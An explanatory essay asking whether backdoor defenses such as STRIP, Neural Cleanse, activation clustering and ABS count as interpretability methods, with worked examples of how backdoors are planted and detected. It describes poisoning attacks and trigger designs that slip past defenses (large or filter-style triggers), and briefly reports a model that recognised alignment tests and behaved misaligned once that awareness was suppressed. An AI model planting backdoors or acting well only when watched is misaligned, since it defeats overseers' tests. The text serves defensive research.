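# Whether classic backdoor defenses count as interpretability methods

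## What is a backdoor, and what can a defense be asked to find?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works normally. Since 2018, security researchers have published many defenses that try to find or remove backdoors. Interpretability is a separate line of research that tries to make neural networks understandable to people. The two fields often examine the same networks with similar mathematics, and it is not settled whether the older security tools count as interpretability tools.

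A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that determine those operations, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of labeled examples are mostly correct. Because nobody writes down the resulting rules, people can't find a backdoor by reading them.

### A patch on a handwritten digit

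Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) give one of the simplest examples in *STRIP*. They picked 600 images from a standard training set of 50,000 small images of handwritten digits, stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed their labels to 7. Then they trained a classifier in the usual way. It classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, which is comparable to a classifier trained on unaltered images. But it classified 99.86% of digits with the square as 7, whatever the digit was.

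The square is the trigger. The 7 is the target label, the output that the backdoor forces. The 99.86% is the attack success rate: the number of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output, divided by the number of triggered inputs. (Real 7s with a square on them count as successes if the tester leaves them in. About one digit in ten is a 7, so even a clean network would score roughly 10% on such a test.)

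*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that ordinary testing misses backdoors. Its digit classifiers, backdoored to label one chosen digit as another, had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. Such a model passes when a buyer tests it on held-out images, because those images are all clean. Gu and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a street-sign classifier, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

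A backdoor can use a trigger other than a patch and can have more than one target label. In another of the *BadNets* experiments, the trigger made the network answer with the digit it was shown plus one. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research program that ran contests in backdoor detection, produced stranger cases. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes colored shapes that worked as triggers only on one class of traffic sign, or only in one part of the sign, and color filters laid over a whole image. It also describes language models that answered a question correctly and then, if the prompt contained a trigger phrase, added an advertisement for a fictional product.

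By this definition, a behavior is a backdoor only if somebody planted it, but the defender usually has only the finished network. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained network that keeps misreading one class can look backdoored. So can a clean network given adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimizes after training to cause a mistake. Networks also learn accidental shortcuts, such as a link between cows and grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. A taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

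Every defense has to make some assumption about the backdoor, such as that the trigger is small, sits in a fixed place, leads to a single label, or is the strongest feature in the training data. Much of the disagreement between published results arises because some tests used attacks that fit the defense's assumption and others used attacks that didn't.

### Six tasks

"Detecting backdoors" can mean several different jobs, and defenders come to them with different things in hand.

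| Task | What the defender usually holds | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model is backdoored | The weights, or only the ability to query the model; some clean inputs; often a labeled collection of clean and backdoored models | A score for the model |
| Find poisoned training examples | The whole untrusted training set and a network trained on it | A list of suspect examples |
| Flag triggered inputs in use | The running model, the inputs as they arrive, a few clean samples | An alarm about one input |
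| Name the target label | A model already known or suspected to be backdoored, with its weights or a way to query it; clean inputs or labeled models | One of the model's classes |
| Reconstruct the trigger | The weights and some clean inputs; sometimes labeled models as well | A pattern, or its place and shape |
| Explain how the network carries the behavior out | The weights and activations, and triggered inputs to set beside clean ones | An account of which parts do what |

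Someone who has bought or downloaded a finished model may need to decide whether it is backdoored without having the training data or knowing the trigger. They may, however, have other models already labeled as clean or backdoored. In the 2022 contest that Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, entrants could train their detectors on 1,000 labeled networks, half of them backdoored. TrojAI provided a similar number at first and fewer later, in some rounds only one clean model and one backdoored one. A defender without labeled models can train some. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained clean and backdoored models on a clean dataset 2% the size of the original training set. They then trained a classifier to judge an unknown model from its outputs on ten queries.

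The usual metric for this task is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four backdoored-clean pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. TrojAI first used a measure that heavily penalized confident mistakes, and the teams spent their time adjusting their detectors' confidence, so the organizers switched to AUROC.

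However, AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, so it does not depend on how common backdoors are. Half the models in a contest may be backdoored, but in a public library of models it might be one in ten thousand. A detector with an excellent AUROC could still raise mostly false alarms in such a library.

**Finding poisoned training examples.** In this case the defender has the training data but doesn't trust it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records its activations for every training example, and looks within each label for examples that form a separate group. A person can then inspect the group itself rather than just a score. For a poisoned traffic-sign dataset, the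 paper shows a mosaic of images labeled "speed limit" that are plainly stop signs with a note stuck on them, so a viewer can immediately see the trigger and the target label. The method can't help someone who buys a finished model without its training data, or someone facing an attacker who edited the weights directly and left the data alone.

**Flagging triggered inputs in use.** *STRIP* runs alongside a deployed model and blends each incoming image with several others. An ordinary 8 gets different labels when blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, but an 8 with the square in its corner is labeled 7 every time. The method measures the spread of the predictions as entropy, which is low when they agree, and flags the image if the entropy falls below a set threshold. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, it let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. The method assumes that the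 trigger overrides everything else in the picture. That assumption works poorly for the add-one backdoor, because the forced answer still depends on the digit, and Xu and colleagues list that kind of attack among those *STRIP* does not detect.

Someone who already suspects a model can ask a defense to name the target label or reconstruct the trigger. The 2022 contest had a separate track for each task, and every network in both was backdoored. In one track, entrants had to name the label. In the other, they had to mark the location and shape of the trigger patch, but didn't have to recover the pattern inside it. Naming the label proved much easier. The best team named the right label for 98.6% of networks, while the best predicted patches had an overlap score of only 28.4% with the real ones (the area the two patches share divided by the area they cover together). Outside contests, the common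 way to reconstruct a trigger is to search for a pattern that reliably pushes clean inputs into the wrong class. NIST notes that these methods assume a trigger at a fixed location.

**Explaining how the network carries the behavior out.** This task is to explain the computation that leads from the trigger to its effect, whereas the other five are to identify bad models, data or inputs, or to describe the trigger and its effect. *BadNets* contains an early attempt. In the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the image) that appeared to detect only the trigger. In a street-sign classifier they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer became active only when the trigger was present.

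Gu and colleagues then tested the finding by intervening. They multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by a factor, then retrained the classifier's final layers on Swedish signs, as a victim might. Raising the factor from 1 to 100 cut the Swedish classifier's accuracy on triggered images from 61.6% to 30.8%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons were somewhat less separate from the rest of the network than the activations suggested. Still, changing a part and watching the behavior change is much better evidence than a correlation. But Gu and colleagues could compare clean and triggered images only because they had planted the backdoor themselves and knew the trigger, which a real defender usually doesn't.

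Removing a backdoor is yet another task. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, treats it separately from detection. A defender can sometimes train a backdoor away without learning what the trigger was.

### Access and understanding

A defender's options depend heavily on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients and the freedom to train the model further. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Papers draw the boundaries differently. Xu and colleagues call a model black-box even when it returns a probability for every class, while Casper and colleagues put sampling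 probabilities in a grey zone between black-box and white-box access. Abad and colleagues include the training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category. The separate category suits backdoors better, because someone who downloads a model can have all its weights without any of its training data.

A defense can use a model's internals without explaining them. Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it, as one of several things that white-box access allows. Stronger attacks and further training are also on the list, and neither requires an explanation of the network. One TrojAI team computed simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the minimum, the mean and various measures of size, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. It reached an AUROC of 0.99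 in one malware-detection round. This method uses the whole network but doesn't show its user what the trigger is or what it does. *STRIP* doesn't use the model's internals, but when it raises an alarm, a person can follow the reason: the model's answer stayed at 7 whatever else was in the picture.

Five families of tools matter for the comparison with interpretability:

- Trigger inversion searches, by optimization, for an input change that reproduces a backdoor's effect.
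- Activation statistics look for unusual groups or directions in the numbers a network computes internally.
- Weight and query classifiers, also called meta-classifiers, take whole models as their inputs, described by their weights or their answers to queries, and label each one clean or backdoored.
- Feature synthesis constructs inputs from scratch that cause a chosen response, so that a person can see what the network reacts to.
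- On language models, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a chosen property.

Critics of interpretability say that it has produced few tools that beat simpler ones at practical jobs. Backdoors look like a good way to test this, because somebody planted them and an experimenter can check which tools find them. But the result depends on which tools count as interpretability methods. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to have been arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially as the models grew larger. That is a practical success for interpretability if trigger inversion is an interpretability method, but it supports the critics if trigger inversion is one of the simpler tools.

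## What makes a method an interpretability method?

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes that authors often call a model interpretable without explaining what they mean, and that the word covers several different ideas. It advises choosing a specific definition before claiming that anything is interpretable. The choice matters for backdoor defenses because a defense can meet one common definition and fail another.

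### Definitions based on human understanding

Lipton sorts ideas of interpretability into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works. In the strictest version, a person could take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A looser version only requires each part to have an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a trained model, often without revealing how it works. It might be a written justification, a picture of what the network responds to, or a list of similar cases (the model calls this tumor malignant because it resembles these other tumors).

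Even a simple type of model can lack transparency. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Post-hoc explanations, in turn, can be plausible but wrong. In a system Lipton describes, one model chooses actions and a second model explains the choices in words. The second model learned to imitate explanations given by human players, so its explanations may sound right without reflecting how the first model chose.

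Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. They argue that people need it when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A machine that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need it, because engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust the result. Safety is harder to specify, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. Backdoors are an extreme example, because the tester doesn't know which input triggers them.

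Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose ways to test an explanation on people. In forward simulation, a person receives the explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and has to work out what change to the input would change it.

The backdoored digit classifier in *STRIP* shows how the counterfactual test would work. Suppose the network correctly classifies a handwritten 3, and the tester asks what would make it output 7 instead. Someone who understood the backdoor would suggest adding a small square in the bottom-right corner, and could pass the test without knowing anything about the network's layers. A definition based on human understanding therefore covers discoveries about a model's behavior as well as its internals.

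In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) define an interpretability method as any process that characterizes an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand. Their survey of more than 300 works focuses on "inner" interpretability, which concerns a network's internal structures and representations. They leave out black-box techniques, adversarial attacks and methods that trace an output back to parts of the input, though they stress that these are no less valuable for safety.

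This boundary can separate two uses of the same technique. Gradients can show how strongly an output depends on each pixel or on each internal neuron. Räuker and colleagues include the neuron version and exclude the pixel version, although the arithmetic is nearly the same.

### What "mechanistic" adds

Mechanistic interpretability has a more demanding goal. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. In practice people use the term much more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses:

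- The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations.
- The broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
- The narrow cultural use covers any work by the community that calls itself mechanistic interpretability, which grew up largely around AI safety.
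- The broad cultural use covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

The cultural uses can't settle whether a backdoor defense is an interpretability method. Security researchers developed many of the classic defenses, so those would fail the narrow cultural test whatever they revealed about a network, while an identical method would pass if someone from the interpretability community had developed it. The broad technical use would admit the TrojAI detector that takes summary statistics of a model's weights, even though its user learns nothing about what the network does.

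The narrow technical use excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and work that only correlates activations with particular inputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate it with induction heads, which help a language model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Attention heads are components that let a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. In this case, some heads find an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever followed it. Some researchers want an even stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head account would fail that standard because it doesn't explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern or turns what it found into the prediction "B".

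Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, from saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influence a model's output. Saliency maps were the dominant interpretability tool for images at the time, but researchers were increasingly skeptical of them.

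*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adopts a standard account from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organized to produce some phenomenon. Describing a mechanism means describing both a regularity and its causes, which shows where someone could intervene to change the result.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four conditions for a valid explanation. It must be model-level (about the network, not the software around it), ontic (referring to real entities inside the model), causal-mechanistic (following a continuous chain of causes), and falsifiable. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes falsifiable explanations as ones that yield testable predictions.

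Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal explanation with statistical relevance, under which X explains Y if and only if

P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y).

X statistically explains Y if learning X changes the probability of Y. Hot weather explains ice cream sales in this sense, but so do shark attacks, which are only correlated with them. Suppose half the models in a collection are backdoored, but 95% of those with an unusual value of some weight statistic are. Then having the unusual value statistically explains being backdoored. A detector could use that difference even if its user had no idea how any of the backdoors worked.

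They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to fit a model. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the ones the model computes. The rule "answer 7 if there is a square in the corner, and otherwise name the digit" would agree with the *STRIP* classifier on roughly 99% of clean digits and more than 99% of digits with the square, so it describes the classifier's behavior very well. But it has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's layers, so it doesn't explain the mechanism.

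Even direct experiments on a network's parts can leave the mechanism unclear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a part matters to a behavior from showing what the part does, which researchers tend to conflate. They give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the bird's singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was misleading about what the region itself does. Something similar happens in neural networks, where later components can partly compensate when researchers disable attention heads.

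In *BadNets*, strengthening the trigger-sensitive neurons strengthened the backdoor. This is good evidence that the neurons were involved, but it doesn't establish what they computed or how they changed the label.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a network may contain information it never uses. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. A classifier may therefore be able to read a property from a model's activations even if that property doesn't affect what the model does.

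Williams and colleagues, however, call a sharp division between behavioral and mechanistic research misleading, because researchers usually have to describe a behavior carefully before they can look for its causes. They also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues compare the attempt to find such a division to "carving neural networks at their joints". Biologists explain some things in terms of organs and others in terms of cells. Similarly, an account of a backdoor could be mechanistic without describing individual neurons.

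### Casper's case for dropping the distinction

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Toward Transparent AI*, later argued that engineers don't need to decide which methods count as interpretability. His post *EIS II* opens with a real failure from 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition system often misclassified Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob, trying to fix it.

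Alice is an expert in mechanistic interpretability. After much work, she identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and she publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. Another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, but the hypothesis is imperfect, and the edited model labels many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices that it contains very few Black people, and recommends retraining on more representative data. This mostly solves the problem without side effects.

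In an earlier draft, Casper defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps people better predict or describe "something novel about a system". He still considered that definition acceptable, but he no longer cared about any particular one. In his view, the tools people call interpretability are interchangeable with other techniques for describing, evaluating and debugging models. His examples include measuring a model's accuracy on a test set, finding an adversarial input that makes it fail, predicting its bias from a bias in its dataset, finding a circuit, and pruning the model to learn, say, that removing 90% of its weights lowers performance by only 2%. He thought each was useful if it helped someone learn or do what they wanted with the model.

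Casper supports this with an argument from Krishnan (2020). People usually want interpretability as a means to some further goal, which may be achievable without anything that looks like an interpretation. Krishnan writes that researchers who focus on interpretability end up "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself" and so overlook other solutions. Krishnan recommends stating the actual goal wherever possible. Casper adds that engineers should judge different classes of solutions by the same standard.

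Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, takes a similar position. The company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward solving practical problems with the simplest methods that work. The team says the new approach is not mechanistic interpretability and calls the semantics unimportant.

One of the team's examples shows that researchers can make use of a model's internals without understanding them well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behavior appeared at a rate of about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had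 only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

### How well the argument holds up

The parable is weak evidence because Casper chose both outcomes. By his account the gap in the training data was real, but Google's fix differed from Bob's. A reader commented under the post that, at least as of 2018, Google had stopped the system from labeling anything as a gorilla.

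*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a better real case. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behavior. Its developers traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used any mechanistic analysis. Potts, who works on interpretability, would still invest in it for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

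Backdoors are already adversarial, and Bob's method only works on them if the defender has the training data, as Bob did. In the traffic-sign dataset that Chen and colleagues studied, a defender with that data could look at the suspicious stop signs, correct their labels and retrain. A company that downloaded only the finished model can't do this.

Casper anticipates the related objection that mechanistic interpretability seems unusually well suited to finding AI systems that are secretly waiting to betray their users. He replies that many serious harms from AI don't involve deception, and that mechanistic work isn't uniquely useful even against deception. The first reply is sound but doesn't help someone concerned with hidden behavior. He gives no argument for the second in this post and refers readers to a later one.

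A correct account of a model's computation can also help people predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried, while a test score only summarizes the inputs somebody has. Defenders need such predictions because they haven't tried the input that triggers the backdoor. Räuker and colleagues value interpretability partly for this reason, since test sets often miss the conditions that a model meets in use. Alice's hypothesis was wrong, but it was specific enough for someone to act on it and discover the error, whereas nobody could use a score of 85% to predict what editing a particular neuron would do.

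Another reader questioned whether it is always fair to judge every method by the same standard. Early electric cars were worse than gasoline cars in every way except their theoretical promise, and perhaps new research tools deserve similar patience. This is a reason to keep funding a method that currently performs worse, but not to use it today when a better one is available.

Casper is right about choosing a tool. If a weight classifier and a circuit analysis are both supposed to find backdoored models, the defender should run them on the same models and use whichever does better. But their results may not contain the same information. A defender who already knows a model is backdoored may still want to know what triggers the backdoor, or which part of the network to repair. Casper says definitions matter little as long as people are clear about what they mean, but a claim that interpretability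 lost a contest isn't clear unless we know which tools counted as interpretability methods.

Judging methods by their usefulness doesn't remove the need for a definition. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes evaluating interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. This is a sensible measure of value, but it can't determine whether a method is an interpretability method, because a test score may lead directly to a decision and a correct description of a circuit may not.

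### Four questions and three places to draw the line

Most of the disagreement is about four questions that apply to any tool. None of these authors proposes them as a set, and they are not a standard test.

1. What does the method read: the model's outputs, its activations or its weights?
2. What does it return: a score, or something a person can understand?
3. Has anyone checked the result by intervening on the model?
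4. Does the result explain how the computation works?

A method's inputs determine who can use it and whether its result could be about the network's internals, but they don't by themselves determine what the user learns.

A method's result counts as understandable here if it describes something the model does, contains or responds to. An overall rating such as "98.86% accurate" or a verdict of "backdoored" doesn't count, even though anyone can understand it. The accuracy figure does help with forward simulation, since a person can predict that the network will name almost any clean digit correctly, but it doesn't help with the counterfactual task of turning a 3 into a 7.

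Intervening on the model means changing its weights or activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The natural way to check a claim about inputs is to change the input, which can confirm what the model responds to but can't show where in the network the response happens. Explaining the computation requires showing that the parts matter and describing what they do and how they work together. The same method may count as an interpretability method in one use but not in another, depending on what the researchers did with the result.

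The answers suggest three places to draw the line around interpretability. These names are also not standard.

Under the narrow definition, a method counts as an interpretability method only if it explains a model's internal computation. This is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical use of "mechanistic interpretability" and to the conditions Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for it. The explanation can be partial, since requiring the complete path from input to output would exclude even the work on induction heads. An explanation that nobody has tested by intervening on the model is only a candidate.

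The middle line includes any finding about the model that a person can understand, whether about its internals or its behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and Lipton's post-hoc explanations both belong here. The definition in *Toward Transparent AI* falls between the narrow and middle lines, depending on how much detail characterizing a computation requires.

The broad line, which is Casper's original definition, admits any method that gives new information about the model. Any method that passes the narrow line also passes the middle and broad ones, and any that passes the middle line also passes the broad one.

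A test-set score and a saliency map show the difference:

| | Test-set score | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Outputs | Gradients, which require the weights and activations |
| What it returns | A number | A picture of the pixels that influence one output |
| Checked by intervention | No | Only if someone runs a further experiment |
| Explains the computation | No | No |
| Narrow line | Fails | Fails |
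| Middle line | Fails | Passes, if the picture really reflects the model |
| Broad line | Passes, if the score is new information | Passes, on the same condition |

A weakness of the broad definition is that it makes a method's status depend on what its user already knew, since running the same test a second time produces nothing new. The definition also excludes very little. When a reader of *EIS II* asked for examples of alignment research that isn't interpretability, the reply was that there weren't many, although most work on "outer alignment" (choosing the right objective for an AI system) was different enough to count.

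Saliency maps may not qualify under the middle line. A program makes one by computing the gradient ∂y/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ, where y is the model's output for one class, and highlighting the pixels where a small change would alter y most. If the square in the corner of a digit is highlighted, a viewer learns that the network's answer depends on that corner. But the map describes only one image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Hu and colleagues add that saliency methods can produce compelling pictures that are only weakly connected to the computation they are meant to explain. Such a picture isn't a finding about the model, even if it is easy to read. One way to check a map is to cover the highlighted pixels and see whether the answer changes. Even a map that passes this check fails the narrow line, because two networks can depend on the same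 pixels but process them quite differently.

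## Does reconstructing a trigger explain the model?

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that reproduces a backdoor's effect. Several later methods build on the version in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which treats a backdoor as a shortcut to its target label. Making a normal network classify every handwritten digit as a 7 would require repainting a good part of each image, but a small square in the corner is enough if the network has a backdoor for 7. A defender can therefore measure, for each label, the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to all inputs. For the target label this change can't be larger than the trigger, and for the other labels it should be much larger.

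### Neural Cleanse step by step

The defender needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labeled clean images. For a given label y, the search has two unknowns. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to replace. The pattern Δ holds the replacement colors. Together they turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it completely. A square in the corner is a mask of 1s in that corner and 0s everywhere else. The search then looks for the m and Δ that minimize, over the clean images,

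loss(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|.

Here f is the network, and the loss is small when the network confidently answers y. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily large patterns are penalized. Too much weight shrinks the pattern until it stops working, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the pattern changing the answer on more than 99% of the clean images. The program uses gradients to change the mask values and colors in many small steps that reduce the total. The mask may take fractional values because small steps would be impossible if each pixel had to be either fully replaced or left alone.

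The program repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

and an abnormally small mask with an index above 2 marks its label as a backdoor's target.

In an invented example, the masks reconstructed for a digit classifier's ten labels have sizes 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 90, 110, 97, 103 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 4, 1, 3, 1, 6, 9, 11, 2, 4 and 79, and their median is 4. The last label's anomaly index is 79/(1.4826 × 4), or about 13.3, so the method flags it. The next highest index, for the mask of size 110, is only about 1.9, and the method ignores unusually large masks anyway.

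The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. For these ten sizes, the standard deviation is about 24.6, so the last label is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions of the same models all stayed below 2. The method also flagged 23 innocent labels in a face-recognition model with 1,283 of them. A threshold of 2 is loose for so many labels, since about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies that far below the middle, which would be 29 labels here. (Chance can't be the whole explanation, because the clean version of that model produced no false alarms.)

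### Is the recovered pattern the planted trigger?

The index is only a score, so if Neural Cleanse is an interpretability method, it is because it recovers a pattern that a person can look at. Wang and colleagues compared the recovered patterns with the planted triggers in all six models. They also examined the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the backdoor.

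| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Mean activation, clean images | With recovered trigger | With planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
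| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

In the first four models, the attacker had poisoned the training data, as in *BadNets*. The recovered patterns appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the planted white squares, with some pixels missing and some in other colors. The last two models came from a different attack, which designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network. For these models, the recovered patterns were in the wrong place, looked different from the planted triggers and were less than a fifth of their size. All the recovered patterns still worked, with success rates above 97.5%.

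Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatches. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and color, and the size penalty removes any pixels the network doesn't need. If so, the recovered pattern shows what the network responds to more accurately than the attacker's original trigger does, though it is less useful for predicting what the attacker will use.

Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in one layer by their response to the recovered trigger and switched off the highest-ranked ones. In the traffic-sign model, switching off 30% of the layer reduced the planted trigger's success rate to nearly zero and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In the Trojan Square model, the same treatment cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two triggers forced the same label through partly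 different neurons, so explaining one would not have fully explained the other.

Retraining gave better results. Wang and colleagues pasted the recovered trigger onto clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each model a little further. The planted trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. For the four *BadNets*-style models, this is good evidence that the recovered trigger matches the planted one, because further training on clean images alone left the success rate above 93%. The evidence is weak for the other two, because clean images alone cut the rate to 10.9% and 0%.

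The search can also miss the trigger entirely. In the traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse stopped flagging the target label once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, because the mask it reconstructed for that label was no longer unusually small. The size limit was 18% of the image for the digit model and 39% for the face model, which had 1,283 labels.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found a much lower limit on a set of small photographs with ten labels. Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that large triggers are harder to detect when there are fewer labels.

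They also showed that the search can settle on the wrong feature. In one network, a yellow rectangle made the classifier label images "airplane". Depending on its random starting point, Neural Cleanse recovered either something close to the rectangle (60% of the time) or a pattern that probably represents a wing (40%). Wings also lead a network to predict "airplane", and the search objective doesn't distinguish planted triggers from ordinary features.

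Some triggers can't be written as a mask and a pattern. Liu and colleagues used Instagram filters as triggers, including one that makes a photograph yellowish and raises its contrast. The filter changes each picture differently, so no fixed patch reproduces it. Given the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of these backdoors, depending on the network. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of existing inversion methods, which look for static patterns in the input.

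### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

Surgeons and scientists have long applied electric currents to parts of the brain to find out what they do. Liu and colleagues do something similar to a network with artificial brain stimulation (ABS). They run the network on a clean image, pick one neuron, and vary its activation while holding the other neurons in its layer at their observed values. As they vary it, they record the output for every label.

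In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal picture of an airplane. As the program raises the activation, little changes until about 70, where the output for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network's prediction changes. If the neuron has the same effect on images of every other label, it may be part of a backdoor. Liu and colleagues look for neurons that raise the output for one label far above all the others on every image they test. A neuron that raises the outputs for two labels probably represents an ordinary feature that the two classes share.

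Some ordinary neurons pass this test, and the test may set a neuron to a value that no real input would produce. So ABS takes the ten most suspicious neurons and runs a trigger inversion for each, searching for a small pattern that raises that neuron's activation while leaving the rest of its layer roughly unchanged. For filter triggers, it searches for a simple transformation of the whole image instead of a patch. If the result changes the network's classification of images that the search didn't use, the result is a candidate trigger, and the change is evidence that the neuron matters.

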